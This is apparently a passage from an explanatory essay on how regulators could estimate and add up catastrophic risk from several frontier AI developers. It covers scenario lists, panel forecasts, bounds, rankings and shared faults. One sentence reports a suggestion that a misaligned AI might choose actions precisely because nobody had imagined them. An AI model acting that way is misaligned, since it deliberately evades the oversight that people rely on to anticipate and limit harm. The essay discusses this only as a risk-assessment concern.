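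In their mathematics, each type of catastrophe contributes its yearly frequency λ multiplied by its average loss ξ, and the contributions add. An analyst who doesn't write scenarios still thinks of some dangers, each with probability π. On average, that analyst underestimates the expected loss from each danger by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $200 billion, for an expected loss of $200 million a year. If an ordinary analysis has a 25% chance of including it, such analyses leave out an average of $150 million a year in expected losses.

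Keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters apart is a good idea. A frightening story can make an event seem more likely, and underwriters who didn't write it may find it easier to call the chance negligible. But in the terrorism exercise, insurers receive a scenario and mainly estimate how large the losses would be. That makes it a much better precedent for estimating damage than for estimating probability, which is harder to estimate for AI. Carpenter and colleagues offer a proposal and a formal model, but don't have underwriters price any AI scenario.

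The probabilities of detailed scenarios are also hard to add. A radioactive bomb going off somewhere in an American city is much more likely than that exact bomb going off at that corner on a Tuesday morning, which has a probability of practically zero. Each scenario therefore has to represent a class of similar events, and the classes mustn't overlap. An attack that used AI to poison a subway, for example, could be counted twice, once under biological or chemical weapons and once under attacks on transport.

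Each new scenario can only raise the total, so a firm that identifies many ways its models could cause harm will look more dangerous than one that identifies few. A regulator could avoid this by giving every developer the same list of scenarios and adding any new ones they find.

How much remains unimagined is harder to judge. A regulator could make a rough estimate by having two teams list scenarios separately. If one team listed 40, the other listed 30 and 20 appeared on both lists, a standard method for counting wildlife would give a total of about 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20). The teams would have found 50 of these, leaving about ten missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because some scenarios are hard for anyone to imagine. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the missing scenarios are.

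Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their list will always omit some scenarios, and that writing scenarios could make analysts overconfident about the rest. Their basic model assumes that catastrophes occur independently, but they recognise that attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new technique, and that damage to a power grid could spread to transport and finance. They point out that a misaligned AI might choose actions precisely because nobody had imagined them, so it may be wise to keep some scenarios secret. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check the total.

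### Asking for the total directly

A panel could skip the addition and estimate the risk to society as a whole, with and without the frontier models. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for similar society-wide probabilities in its surveys on biological risk.

Asking the panel for a single estimate of the risk from all developers avoids double counting, because the panel never has to decide which firm's model an attacker used. The estimate includes developers that have published nothing, and dangers that arise only when people combine several firms' models. The panel also doesn't need a separate estimate of how often firms fail together, although its members still have to consider this when they make their estimate.

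The disadvantage is that a single total doesn't show how much risk each firm contributes. If a developer halved the risk from its own models, the panel might not change its answer. The organisers could also ask for the total with each firm's models removed in turn, which would take ten extra questions for ten firms. But if the answers were 0.30% with a firm and 0.29% without it, the difference would be far smaller than the panel's uncertainty about either figure.

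Asking about the whole doesn't solve the problem of omissions either. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. When the list left out several major causes, participants moved only a small part of the missing probability to "all other problems". Experienced mechanics did little better. A panel asked about AI catastrophe may likewise give too little weight to dangers that don't come to mind.

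The two methods are more useful together. Suppose the firms' figures add up to 0.05% a year and a panel estimates 0.5%. The firms may be too optimistic, the list may lack companies or scenarios, or the panel may be exaggerating. The organisers could ask the panel to divide its 0.5% among the firms' categories and "other". If most of it went to "other", the next step would be to write more scenarios, but if most went to a category the firms had already assessed, the next step would be to check the firms' estimates.

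### When a bound or a ranking is enough

Many decisions don't require a precise total. Suppose a government sets a limit of 1% a year for the chance of at least one AI catastrophe. If ten firms can each show that their risk is below 0.05%, the total can't exceed 0.5%, however their failures are related. If one firm has a risk of 2%, that firm alone exceeds the limit. How the failures are related matters only when the limit lies between the largest single risk and the sum, as a 5% limit would for ten firms at 1% each.

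An inspectorate with enough staff to visit two firms a month only needs to rank the firms by risk. Errors common to all the firms don't change the ranking, but differences in method can reverse it, so the firms have to report the same statistic with the same degree of caution.

Governments do need a total across firms to decide how much to spend on defences against AI-enabled attacks, or how much to charge the industry for the expected damage. For these purposes they should add the firms' mean expected harms, counting each harm once. To set up a compensation fund, they also need to know the chance of several disasters in one year, because a fund large enough for an average year may be far too small for a bad one. Assuming that the firms' risks are independent could understate this chance and leave victims without compensation.

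The benefit of repairing a shared fault needs a separate calculation, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can understate it. In the example with ten firms and a shared fault that causes a fifth of the risk, repairing the fault would lower that chance only from 7.9% to 7.7%, but it would prevent a fifth of the catastrophes expected from the ten firms. If the catastrophes did similar and separate harm, the repair would reduce expected harm by twice as much as eliminating all the risk from any one firm.

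Each of the ten firms would gain only a tenth of that benefit, so each has less reason to pay for the repair than society does. A regulator could require the shared supplier to make the repair, or divide the cost among the firms. Nobody is currently responsible for the total risk. Anterola and colleagues note that no existing body can compel audits and enforce a common minimum across companies.
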